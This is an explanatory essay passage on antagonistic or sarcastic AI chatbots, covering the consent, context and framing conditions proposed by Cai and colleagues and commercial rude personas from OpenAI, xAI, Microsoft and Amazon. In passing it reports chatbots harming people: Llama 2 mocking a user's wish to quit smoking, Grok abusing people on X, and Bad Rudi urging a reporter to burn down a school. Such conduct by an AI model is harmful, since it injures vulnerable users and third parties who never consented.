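Cai and colleagues set three conditions for using antagonism responsibly. Consent means that users choose it, know what to expect and can stop at any time. Consent to harsh criticism of an idea does not extend to attacks on the user's identity. Context covers the user's mood and circumstances. Framing gives the hostility a purpose or a story, as when the Coming-Out Assistant plays a homophobic relative and the user knows it is acting. The researchers also recommend that designers try the system on themselves first and give users a chance to discuss or reflect on the experience afterwards.

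These conditions closely match the reasons a violation can seem benign. Consent and framing introduce another rule that permits the insult, and playing a part distances the user somewhat from the words. Context determines whether the insult touches something the user cares about that day.

However, people who agree to rude replies may not always want them. A person who switches on a sarcastic chatbot on a cheerful evening may still have it on after a bereavement. Someone who uses it daily and has one very bad day in 20 will use it on about 18 such days a year. Cai and colleagues recognise that a system may work for a user one day and not the next, and that even a well-briefed person who is free to leave can still be harmed. An emergency stop can prevent further remarks, but the user will already have read the one that made them want to stop.

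Asking users how they feel before each session would help, but it would be tedious, and people would soon click through the question. Some of the workshop teams wanted to judge the user's mood automatically from chats, social media or even brain sensors. The researchers warn that such measurements may be wrong, and the system would then be harsh when the user was in no mood for it.

People who are depressed or isolated are a harder problem, since they may choose harsh treatment because they think they deserve it. They have consented in the ordinary sense, but an insult is not benign if they believe it. The content of a reply can also be harmful, as well as its tone. During the researchers' own trials, Llama 2 called giving up smoking "a stupid idea" and said the user probably wasn't serious.

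Children may not understand what they are agreeing to or recognise that a character is not real. Cai and colleagues want restrictions that protect children while leaving adults free to choose. This is difficult for the Coming-Out Assistant because its intended users are young. The assistant would also need a model that can produce homophobic abuse, and other people could use that model to attack real people. Cai and colleagues suggest that some systems may need restricted access, but offer no complete solution.

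### Rudeness as a setting

Several companies have since offered bluntness or sarcasm as an option. In 2025, OpenAI gave ChatGPT a weary, sarcastic voice called Monday and later a personality called Cynic. Microsoft's Copilot gained a blunt "real talk" style that challenges users' assumptions but is not meant to be rude. xAI went much further with an "unhinged" voice for Grok and Bad Rudi, a foul-mouthed cartoon red panda. In 2026, Amazon added an adults-only "Sassy" style to its assistant Alexa+.

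A user who chooses such a setting clearly consents to rudeness, and a named character provides some framing. People who met Grok's abuse on X in July 2025 had neither. But the setting does little about context, because it normally stays on until the user changes it. It also doesn't guarantee that the chatbot will keep to the kind of rudeness the user wanted. Bad Rudi, for example, encouraged a TechCrunch reporter to burn down a school.

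Public evidence about how users respond to these personalities is mostly anecdotal. OpenAI kept its cynical option when it expanded the list in November 2025, which suggests the option had not failed badly, but a company may lose little by keeping an unpopular setting. Praise from regular users doesn't reflect the views of people who tried such a setting and switched it off.

For a fairer test, researchers would recruit people who ask for a sarcastic chatbot, then give a random half of them that version and the rest the standard one. After a month, they would compare the two groups' enjoyment, satisfaction and trust. They would also need to keep tracking people who switched the sarcastic version off. Even good results would apply only to people who chose sarcasm, and a child who borrows a parent's phone may get the sarcastic chatbot without choosing it.
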